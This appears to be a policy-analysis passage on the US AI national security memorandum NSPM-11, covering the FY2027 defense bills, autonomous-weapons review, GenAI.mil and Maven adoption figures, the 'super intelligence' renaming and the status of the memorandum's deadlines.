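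Republican committee leaders presented the defense bill as support for Trump. The House Armed Services Committee said the bill would advance more than 65 of his executive orders and legislative proposals. Roger Wicker, the Senate committee's chairman, credited his version with "thoughtful approaches on artificial intelligence", The Washington Times (2026) reported. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) instead interprets both bills as efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. Both descriptions are partly right on AI, because the bills encourage its adoption while limiting how the Pentagon may use some systems. By August, lawmakers were attacking the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

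### What a statute can do

A future president could rescind NSPM-11 as easily as Trump rescinded NSM-25, but could not repeal a statute without Congress. Basumallik and colleagues cite lasting policies that Congress made through defense authorization acts. The 2019 act effectively barred the government from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and the 2026 act bans some foreign AI products, including DeepSeek.

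The memorandum's planned computing facilities and test range also need money from Congress. The authorization act permits spending, but the money comes from separate appropriations acts. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October, but the Senate's defense appropriations bill was still a committee draft in mid-November (Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026)).

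Lawmakers also use small sums as leverage. One section of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would limit the Air Force secretary's travel money until Congress gets a briefing on a laboratory project. Two others would limit travel money for the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael.

Some existing law already overlaps with the memorandum. The 2026 act has nearly two dozen AI provisions, by Basumallik and colleagues' count, and three of them bear directly on Trump's orders:

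- **Assessing models:** A Pentagon team must develop a standard way to assess AI models by 1 June 2027, and the department must assess its major systems by 1 January 2028. NSPM-11 told agencies to speed up purchasing by 3 October 2026, long before either date. "Major" also means at least 500 users a year, so a translator that 40 analysts use might never get an assessment.
- **Securing contractors:** The Pentagon must write security standards against insiders, poisoned data and tampering, and apply them to AI contractors through its purchasing rules or similar means. This goes further than the memorandum's security baseline, which reaches companies only if agencies choose to put it in contracts.
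- **Planning for advanced AI:** A committee of senior officials must send Congress a policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI by 31 January 2027. By the end of June, there was no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up, though the deadline was 1 April.

### Nguyen's case for codification and Horowitz's doubt

Nguyen wants Congress to use the defense and intelligence bills to write into law the memorandum's main elements: the revised weapons rules, the mechanisms for testing and accountability, and the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance. He argues that the executive branch should not decide alone where unlawful surveillance begins, and that legislation would turn the administration's stance into a credible commitment.

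Copying the surveillance ban into a statute, as Nguyen proposes, would add little unless Congress also settled open questions, such as the purchase of location records. Nguyen would also codify the new weapons rules once Hegseth issues them, but no revised directive is public.

Statutes can also become outdated. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a detailed law on autonomous weapons could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to review it. An expiry date makes sense for technical standards but less sense for a rule about which officials must approve a weapon, because the reason for requiring several senior officials to sign does not change with each new model.

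Horowitz considers trust the memorandum's central problem. He describes a breakdown in trust between the White House and Congress, and growing concern that parts of the administration may not feel bound by rules Congress sets. If they do not, writing rules into law would alone achieve less than Nguyen hopes.

The Anthropic cases offer some evidence for each view. Judge Lin set aside one designation partly because Hegseth had skipped steps that Congress required. Anthropic could not have made that argument if only a presidential memorandum had required those steps. But the D.C. Circuit excused the lack of advance notice under the other law. Legal limits help most when they are specific, somebody has the right to sue, and courts are willing to enforce the procedure.

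### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

The House passed its bill, H.R. 8800, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, MeriTalk reported. On 14 July, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on their chamber's version, S. 4784, in a 50 to 46 vote that fell short of the 60 needed. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited Trump's military actions involving Iran and the bill's cost, not AI. On 15 October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's text.

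None of the provisions in the table was law in early December, and it was unclear which a compromise would include. The House entries on weapons policy and rapid deployment describe the committee's text.

| Subject | Bill | What it would require | Effect on NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons policy | House | An update of Directive 3000.09 within a year of enactment, with clear human responsibility and rules for planning and targeting software | Restrains it, by specifying content Trump left open |
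| Weapons review | Senate | The existing senior review, plus standards for supervision, testing and records | Restrains it, because Hegseth could not abolish the review alone |
| Nuclear weapons | Senate | No use of AI for a decision to launch or detonate one | Restrains it, with a limit missing from the public text |
| Domestic surveillance | Senate | Protections less specific than those in other Democratic bills | Restrains it, but probably only slightly |
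| AI failures | Both | A House program to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities; a Senate repository for failures and near misses | Supports testing and monitoring |
| Choice of vendors | Senate | Competition in AI purchasing and alternative models on the Pentagon's generative AI platform | Supports the use of several vendors |
| Rapid deployment | House | A framework for deploying AI models quickly | Supports faster adoption |
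| Model security | Senate | Reporting of insider threats at large AI contractors, and prototypes of secure data centers | Supports the security orders, with a duty to report as well as voluntary help |

The Senate's weapons provisions are the most detailed. According to Liang, weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, and record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that the weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. That requirement would have little effect unless Congress also rejected the Pentagon's proposed cut to the office's budget.

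The Senate wording could be stricter than Directive 3000.09. The hypothetical Army drone that hunts tanks after losing its radio link could pass the current review if it had a safe way to break off. Under the Senate text, lawyers would have to decide whether a means of intervention must work throughout the flight, which would rule the drone out, or whether a working link at launch and an automatic fail-safe are enough, in which case it could pass. The looser reading fits better with a bill that, as Liang writes, largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons.

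The Senate text also does not directly address the directive's waivers, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still waive the senior review in an emergency. To keep Hegseth from narrowing the review with a new definition, Congress would have to define what it means for an operator to "select" a target.

The House text would extend the policy to AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. It would cover, for example, a program that ranks 20 bridges and recommends bombing three, even though the program is not an autonomous weapon because an officer makes the choice. Bryan Clark, of the Hudson Institute think tank, called this a "big change" and said the military had used many such systems to plan strikes in Iran. In ordinary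 planning, people with different expertise check one another's work, while a model's reasoning may be almost impossible to follow. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, favored oversight but worried that officials would be slow to loosen the restrictions as the technology improved.

This is the more important extension because AI that recommends targets is already in use. But the House would let the Pentagon write the rules and give it a year to do so. The strongest version would combine the House's scope with the Senate's specific standards.

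The known provisions mostly support the memorandum on vendor terms. None of the AI sections listed in the Senate bill has a title about disabling or changing deployed models, or about a vendor's right to limit use, so Congress may leave the central issue in the Anthropic dispute to contracts and courts. One section, from Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, addresses the military's dependence on AI, which the vendor clause is meant to make safe. They want the Pentagon to study whether troops who use AI lose essential skills.

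The Senate bill would also provide a legal basis for Hegseth's planned drone command. Liang lists the command's duties as preparing forces, joint training, interoperability, doctrine, and operations through other commands. The list does not mention developing weapons, which Hegseth's plan may include.

### The intelligence bill and separate proposals

Provisions addressed to the Pentagon would not bind the CIA or the FBI. Congress normally sets rules for those agencies' intelligence work in the intelligence authorization bill, which it often attaches to the defense act. It is unclear whether the fiscal 2027 version contains any provisions on NSPM-11's surveillance ban, vendor clause or security orders. Without them, the defense bill could tighten the rules for half of the Intelligence Community's organizations while the other half remained subject only to the memorandum.

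Several separate bills have mattered mainly as sources of text. The Senate committee took most of its weapons language from a bill that Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced on 8 June. It also used substantial parts of a bill by Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Democrats Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin also made proposals. Republicans accepted the Reed–Coons text into the base bill, which suggests that human control of weapons divides the parties less than surveillance does.

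Gillibrand's bill of 2 June would go further on nuclear weapons by banning AI from targeting as well as launch decisions. It also covers companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon, and lists theft first among the incidents they would have to report (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). Her October bill with Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would add voluntary guidance for large AI contractors to the reporting duties, Vincent reported. Section 1634 of the Senate defense bill covers a similar subject, so the idea could become law through either bill. There is no sign that Congress had passed any of these bills on its own by early December.

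Outside groups kept pressing for limits in the defense bill. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for provisions to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They will choose the committee chairs, who decide which hearings to hold and can issue subpoenas without the president's approval. A Democratic chair could call Lutnick and Bessent without Scott's agreement, or ask Hegseth under oath whether he has revised Directive 3000.09. Officials may still delay or refuse to answer, and court disputes over secret documents can take years. Vendors may also be more cautious about answering Congress, since Trump's order of 20 November requires them to tell the White House about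 congressional requests.

The Senate must also confirm four-star commanders. If the internal schedule for the Autonomous Warfare Command holds, Hegseth will have a nominee by 7 January, and senators can make their votes depend on answers about weapons review.

Either house can leave money for the test range or new computing facilities out of a spending bill. But a new limit on surveillance or a repeal of the vendor clause needs a law. Most bills need 60 votes to reach a final vote in the Senate, and Trump could veto the result. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Congress overrode Trump's veto of the fiscal 2021 defense bill on 1 January 2021.

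Bills that have not become law expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Republicans therefore have a reason to finish the defense bill in December, while they still control both chambers. If they fail, Democrats can start again with stricter language on surveillance, but they will need a text that Trump will sign or that two-thirds of each chamber will support.

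## September to December 2026: how far agencies sped up adoption

By 22 September 2026, 1.7 million of the Pentagon's roughly three million staff had used GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models. About 1.3 million people had used it before Trump signed NSPM-11, so the memorandum cannot explain most of that growth. The memorandum's adoption orders address purchasing, computing power, duplicated work and a shortage of people who understand AI, all of which could slow further growth. It is unconfirmed whether officials met the deadlines for any of these orders.

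### Purchasing and computing power

In section 4(a), Trump told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors, so that their staff would no longer have worse models than the public. The White House blamed slow adoption on "undue bureaucracy" under previous administrations.

The process could also be slow under Trump. In December 2025 the Pentagon planned to add ChatGPT, Grok and Claude to GenAI.mil soon after Google's Gemini (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The dispute with Anthropic ended the plan for Claude. In June OpenAI still expected ChatGPT to arrive in early July (Konkel and Kelley 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). The Pentagon announced both ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August, almost nine months after the original plan, although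 Hegseth had set a goal in January of deploying models within 30 days of their public release. Until the end of August, the platform's users depended on a single outside vendor, Google, a kind of dependence the memorandum criticizes.

Faster buying can also lead agencies to repeat mistakes more quickly. In April, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that the Pentagon and three other agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, such as which contract terms on testing had worked. Section 4(a) does not require them to collect these lessons.

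The computing plan in section 4(b) responds to a shortage that Pentagon officials describe openly. James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that the department can't train a model on classified data in a commercial data center. It needs secure facilities, which are expensive. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has asked Congress to fund a program, AI Arsenal, that would pay for government-owned data centers run by contractors and for computing equipment in containers that troops can use in the field.

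Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, worries about demand for computing power as well as supply. "AI is getting put into everything. That scares me," he said, explaining that the department lacks the computing capacity. He wants each model to be the right size for its job. If a million people fill out travel forms with the largest available model, they use chips that an intelligence analyst may need for something harder. The memorandum's adoption pillar is in tension with this because it calls for frontier models to be "broadly available", though the adaptation pillar also calls for agencies to choose technology suited to its intended use.

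It is unconfirmed whether the president's science adviser and the budget director finished the computing plan by 3 September, or whether AI Arsenal is part of it.

### The Genesis Mission and shared models

Section 4(d) extends the Genesis Mission to national security. Trump launched the mission in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The White House fact sheet on the launch puts the energy secretary in charge of combining the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and researchers in one system. The system is to be "closed-loop", which generally means that a model proposes an experiment, a laboratory runs it, and the result shapes the next proposal. The laboratories also do nuclear weapons work, so they already have secure computers and staff with clearances. Trump did not specify what the security work should produce, and it is unclear what the Energy Department had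 done on it by December.

The exchanges in section 4(f) are meant to stop agencies from paying for the same work twice. Suppose an Army unit has adapted its radio translator to a rare dialect that the CIA also needs. Through an exchange, the CIA could get the Army's model, or the recordings used to adapt it, instead of making its own. Trump wants the exchanges to work across several "enclaves", which are closed parts of a network with their own access rules.

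Moving a model between enclaves raises security and licensing problems. A model trained on top-secret messages may repeat parts of them in its answers, so an agency cannot simply put it on a network for secret information. The vendor's license may also cover only the agency that bought the model. Officials had to "initiate" the exchanges by 3 October, so a small pilot project would have met the deadline, but it is unconfirmed whether they started one.

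### Recruits, a reserve and training

Companies have much of the expertise in AI. They produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, according to a Stanford University estimate that GAO cites. Section 5(a) therefore directs agencies to use special hiring and pay powers, which let them offer more money or skip parts of the usual federal hiring process.

Section 5(b) required the personnel director to start setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of outside experts who won't leave their jobs but would help the government when needed. The memorandum does not say whether they would be paid, what clearance they would need or how the government would handle conflicts of interest. Conflicts of interest matter most, because many of the best-qualified people work for vendors. A Google engineer could help investigate a malfunctioning drone with little risk of a conflict, but shouldn't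 advise the Pentagon on whether to replace Gemini. The government would also have to vet members in advance, because an expert without a clearance could do little in a crisis involving classified systems.

The training curriculum in section 5(c) must cover how to use AI within the rules and what current models can and cannot do. The Pentagon already had a team, the GenAI.mil Task Force, that helps units adopt its tools. By July 2026 it was streamlining work for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, according to Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*. The task force gives practical help to particular units, while the curriculum is meant for the whole national security enterprise. It is unconfirmed whether the curriculum or the reserve had begun by the October deadline.

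### Users of GenAI.mil

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025. Two months later it had more than a million users, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. By then, five of the six military branches had made it their preferred AI platform, as DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reported.

Growth then slowed. *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (CDO Magazine, 2026) reported 1.3 million users on 22 May, two weeks before the memorandum. Emil Michael put the number at 1.5 million on 12 June (DefenseScoop, 2026), and *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) put it at almost 1.7 million by 2 July. Mazol also gave a figure of 1.7 million on 22 September.

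That same week in September, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed the figure in its headline to a senior Pentagon official. This is hard to reconcile with Mazol's figure, because weekly users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the platform. Either the two officials were counting differently or one of them was wrong. Mazol may have been repeating the July figure. If so, growth continued over the summer, and the apparent standstill comes from an old number.

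These totals count people who have tried the platform, many of whom may rarely go back. By 22 May users had entered about 57 million prompts, or roughly 44 each since December. Michael's claim in June that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" is therefore not credible, because at one prompt a day each, they would have entered 57 million prompts in 38 days. Mazol's estimate that about half a million people used generative AI nearly every day for their jobs is more believable (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). That is still about one in six of the Pentagon's staff, whereas only 80,000 people used generative AI at all before the platform existed.

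### Classified networks and Maven

GenAI.mil's three model families are cleared for sensitive but unclassified work, such as planning, policy and logistics documents. Progress on classified networks is less clear. The White House said in its June fact sheet on the memorandum that the May agreements with eight companies put advanced AI "directly in the hands of our warfighters". But in September, Mazol said the Pentagon was "going to proliferate" frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks and to special access programs, which have even tighter restrictions. Some units may have had these models by then, but it is unclear how many models were available or how many people could use them.

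The best-documented AI system in military operations is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines data and intelligence from separate military systems and speeds up the selection of targets. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by 22 September. Mazol linked the increase to Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. Stanley said Maven had helped the military hit 13,000 targets there in 38 days. He presented this as a success, but the number measures speed and doesn't show how many of the targets were correct.

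The Pentagon had also decided before June to expand Maven. In March its deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make Maven a formal program by the end of September. On 1 October the Marine Corps began a large expansion of its Maven licenses, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that all the service's commands can now use it.

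Maven has spread to office work too. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) describes its use for logistics, readiness and budgeting. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analyzing data. One system is easier to learn and maintain than several, but the military now depends more on Palantir, although the memorandum calls for diverse suppliers. The Pentagon may be able to change the models that run inside Maven, but replacing the platform itself would be much harder.

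### Rules for AI-assisted software

On 31 August Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed a 37-page software instruction, which took effect on 8 September. The instruction encourages programmers to use AI but treats whatever a model writes as "unverified input", as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*.

Suppose a programmer asks a model to rewrite the part of the translation tool that checks passwords. The programmer remains fully accountable for the result. The new code must pass the same reviews and security tests as code written by hand, and because it affects security, a person must approve it. The team must record which model and version it used, so that officials can find the affected software if the model turns out to make a certain kind of mistake. The programmer may not paste the existing code into a public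 chatbot, and contracts with approved AI services should guarantee that vendors won't train outside models on it.

These rules are more specific than anything in NSPM-11's accountability pillar, and they identify who must do the checking. Their main drawback is the time they take, because a model can write code much faster than people can review it. Teams will either wait for reviewers or be tempted to approve changes they have barely read.

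### Growth before and after the memorandum

Officials attributed the growth in use to causes other than the memorandum. Mazol attributed Maven's growth to the war. Michael, speaking a week after the signing, said GenAI.mil had grown because the Pentagon gave people one obvious place to go and stopped worrying about unclear rules. The White House's June fact sheet described the memorandum as a way to "meet surging demand", so the demand already existed.

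GenAI.mil gained users faster around the time of the signing, adding almost 400,000 between 22 May and 2 July. But about half of that increase had come by 12 June, too early for the memorandum to have changed much. The new users were also joining an existing platform, and the new purchasing procedures were not due until October. ChatGPT and Grok arrived after the signing, but under a plan from December 2025. Davies's instruction fits the memorandum's policy, though Harper's account does not connect the two.

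Hegseth's January strategy explains most of what the Pentagon did better than NSPM-11 does, because it had already ordered rapid adoption. NSPM-11 was more likely to make a difference at agencies the strategy did not bind, such as the CIA, but all the figures on use come from the Pentagon. The clearest sign of an effect would be that, after October, models reached government networks at several agencies sooner after their public release. ChatGPT's slow arrival is a baseline for that comparison.

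### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". Dickey's *AI by any other name?* points out that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. NSPM-11 takes its definition of AI from a statute, so it still covers the same systems.

In October the State Department began using "super intelligence" in emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but kept "artificial intelligence" in legal language and historical records, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman's *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (2026). On 13 November the Pentagon changed the name of Stanley's office from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to the Super Intelligence Office. Its programs, solicitations and partnerships continue as before,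 according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

"Superintelligence" normally means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, so the new name can mislead. A Pentagon announcement about "SI tools" may refer to a chatbot that summarizes documents. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. Trump disagreed on 4 December, saying "It's not artificial, it's super", and he has called people who don't use the term "the enemy". Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still write "AI".

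### The White House Accord

Also on 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House is considering whether to make it binding.

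In early December the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set deadlines, The Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Standards for internal controls and reviews by their boards are to follow in January 2027, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

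Outside auditors could find problems that a company's own staff have missed or kept quiet about. But a company that hires its auditor can also replace it, which is a familiar weakness of financial audits. Audits would be a stronger check if the auditors also reported to the government or published their findings, but it is unclear whether they will do either.

The accord and NSPM-11 overlap only in part. Four of the six signatories are among the eight companies that agreed in May to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Through the accord, the White House has accepted Anthropic as a partner on safety, but the company is not among the eight because the Pentagon still excludes it as a supply chain risk. Nothing public suggests that hiring an auditor would end the exclusion.

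### Status of the dated orders

In the table, "unconfirmed" means that public information does not show whether officials completed the task. Some of the work may be finished but secret.

| Order | Due in 2026 | Responsible | Public status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update Directive 3000.09, 3(a) | 3 September | Defense secretary | No revised version published |
| Policy for AI in national security systems, 3(c) | 3 September | Committee on National Security Systems, budget director | Unconfirmed |
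| Classified annex, 3(d) | 3 September | Nobody named | Unconfirmed |
| Computing plan, 4(b) | 3 September | President's science adviser, budget director | Unconfirmed; Pentagon has asked Congress to fund AI Arsenal |
| Faster purchasing procedures, 4(a) | 3 October | Defense secretary, Director of National Intelligence, heads of agencies with intelligence offices | Unconfirmed |
| Security partnerships with companies, 4(c) | 3 October | Defense and energy secretaries, Director of National Intelligence, NSA director | Unconfirmed; public advisory on distillation issued in September |
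| Data and model exchanges, 4(f) | 3 October | Defense and energy secretaries, Director of National Intelligence, NSA director | Unconfirmed |
| Reserve of outside experts, 5(b) | 3 October | Personnel director | Unconfirmed |
| Training curriculum, 5(c) | 3 October | Defense secretary, Director of National Intelligence | Unconfirmed |
| Joint strategy on AI risk, 5(e) | 3 October | Defense secretary, Director of National Intelligence, NSA director | Unconfirmed |
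| Standard testing methods, 5(f) | 3 October | Defense secretary through the NSA, Director of National Intelligence | Unconfirmed |
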